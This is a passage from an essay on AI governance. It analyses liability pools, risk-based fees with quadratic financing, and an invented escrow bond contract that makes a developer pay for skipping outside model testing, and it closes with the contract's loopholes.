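Friedman has proposed that developers share the cost of each other's catastrophes. If one developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would cover the excess, in proportion to how risky each of them was. They would then have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools. To stop developers from relying on their rivals' money, the others would normally pay only once the responsible developer had nothing left. There could be exceptions if that developer's collapse would be dangerous, for instance because a less scrupulous company would buy what remained.

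Friedman suggests estimating how risky a developer is from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those figures are easy to obtain, but they mostly measure size. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small reckless one, and it couldn't reduce its share by testing its models better. The formula would reward care only if it used evidence from auditors.

The American nuclear industry already has such a pool. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers damage beyond that. The law requires this arrangement, and nuclear companies also belong to a mutual insurer that helps police them.

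*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay compulsory fees to the government, which would cover catastrophes too large for anyone else to insure. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate each company's risk, and riskier companies would pay more. A developer would owe fees even if it kept all its safety commitments. The government would use the fees to top up developers' contributions to safety research by a formula called quadratic financing, in which a project gets the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three developers give $1 million each, the project receives $9 million, of which $6 million is public money. If one developer gives the whole $3 million, the project receives no public money. The formula therefore favours research that several developers want.

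In one possible design, five developers each deposit $1 billion into a pool, and the agreement takes effect once all five have paid. A developer that breaks its promise forfeits its deposit to a safety fund. Taking the other four deposits too would be the simplest way to make developers watch each other, but it could punish a developer that kept its promise. If each of its four rivals had a 5 percent chance of breaking their promise, that developer would have a 19 percent chance of losing $1 billion. If it lost only $100 million for each rival's breach, its expected loss would be $20 million, and it would still have a reason to press its rivals on whether they were keeping their promises.

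*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could one day make such agreements themselves through software, for example by promising not to build systems above a certain capability without safeguards as long as others did the same. Software could release the deposits automatically, but someone would still have to report truthfully what had happened inside each company. A developer could also get round a promise that depended on its agent's behaviour by shutting the agent down.

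### An illustrative contract

A cash bond from a single developer needs agreement from fewer people than any other direct stake. The contract below uses such a bond to back a promise of outside testing. Its figures and terms are invented, and a real contract would be longer.

Under one proposed agreement, a developer deposits $1 billion with an escrow agent by 1 March 2027 and keeps the interest. The agreement covers every flagship model, defined as one that scores at least three points above the developer's last tested model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that any customer, or more than half the developer's staff, can first use between 1 April and 31 December 2027. Before that first use, an evaluator named in the annex must have had six weeks to test the model without safeguards and must have published a signed report. The developer sends its proof to a panel by 31 October 2028, and missing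 proof or a refused request for records counts as a breach. The developer and a consumer group each name one panel member, and those two choose a chair. No member may own shares in an AI developer or have worked for one, and the escrow agent pays the panel a fee fixed in advance. The panel rules by 30 November 2028. The developer or the recipient may appeal within 14 days to a retired judge named in the annex, who considers only whether the panel misread the agreement or had a conflict of interest, and who rules by 31 December 2028. On 15 January 2029 the escrow agent returns the deposit if the developer met the terms or released no flagship model. Otherwise it pays the deposit to a charity that prepares hospitals for biological and chemical attacks, and the charity cannot waive or sell its claim. A developer that reports an unintentional breach within 14 days of finding it, and withdraws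 the model until the evaluator has finished, forfeits only $100 million. Nobody may change the amount, the dates or the test, and changes to the developer's safety policy have no effect. If the evaluator cannot do the work, the panel appoints a substitute named in the annex after 30 days' public notice. If the panel finds by 31 December 2031 that the developer hid a breach or faked evidence, the developer owes the charity $1 billion, less anything already forfeited, and it must provide a bank guarantee for this sum before it gets its deposit back. The developer, its directors and its executives may not hold anything that pays out if the developer breaches the agreement.

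Clause 8 borrows from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes lower penalties for companies that find a violation through regular audits, report it promptly and correct it, unless they acted in bad faith. The recipient in clause 7 plausibly has an interest in whether the test takes place, which could help the clause under the British rule on penalties that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites.

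Outsiders can check fairly easily whether an evaluator had the model for six weeks, so suppose they would catch a breach 90 percent of the time. A developer that skipped the test would then expect to lose $1.17 billion, including the earlier $300 million for damage to its reputation in the calculation. The careless developer wouldn't sign, because it had only $800 million to gain from being believed. The careful one had $300 million to gain after paying for its tests. Leaving $1 billion idle for 22 and a half months would cost it about $190 million, so signing is still worthwhile, but it would refuse if it thought the panel had more than about a 9 percent chance of wrongly ruling against it.

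#### Weaknesses that remain

The stake is too small for a serious race. If waiting for the test cost $2 billion, the developer would need the stake of just over $1.9 billion calculated earlier to hold it to its promise. Leaving that much money idle would cost about $360 million, more than the careful developer stands to gain. A bank guarantee from the start might be cheaper than a deposit, although a bank could still ask for cash security from a company that has never made a profit.

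A developer might also release the model deliberately and claim it was an accident. It could gain two weeks of publicity and new customers, then report the error and lose $100 million. Withdrawing the model would limit what it gains, but if it had let people download the weights, it could no longer withdraw the model. The panel would have to judge what the company's leaders intended, which is much harder than reading an evaluator's access records.

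Some dangerous models fall outside the agreement. A model built for biology could give unusual help with weapons without raising its score on a general index by three points. Just under half the staff could use an untested flagship model for months, and that would be enough people to build its successor.

The bank guarantee protects the charity if the developer goes bankrupt, but it expires when clause 10 does. The developer would owe nothing under the contract for a fake discovered in 2032.

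And as with the rewritten promise it builds on, the developer can ignore the evaluator's findings and still get its $1 billion back.
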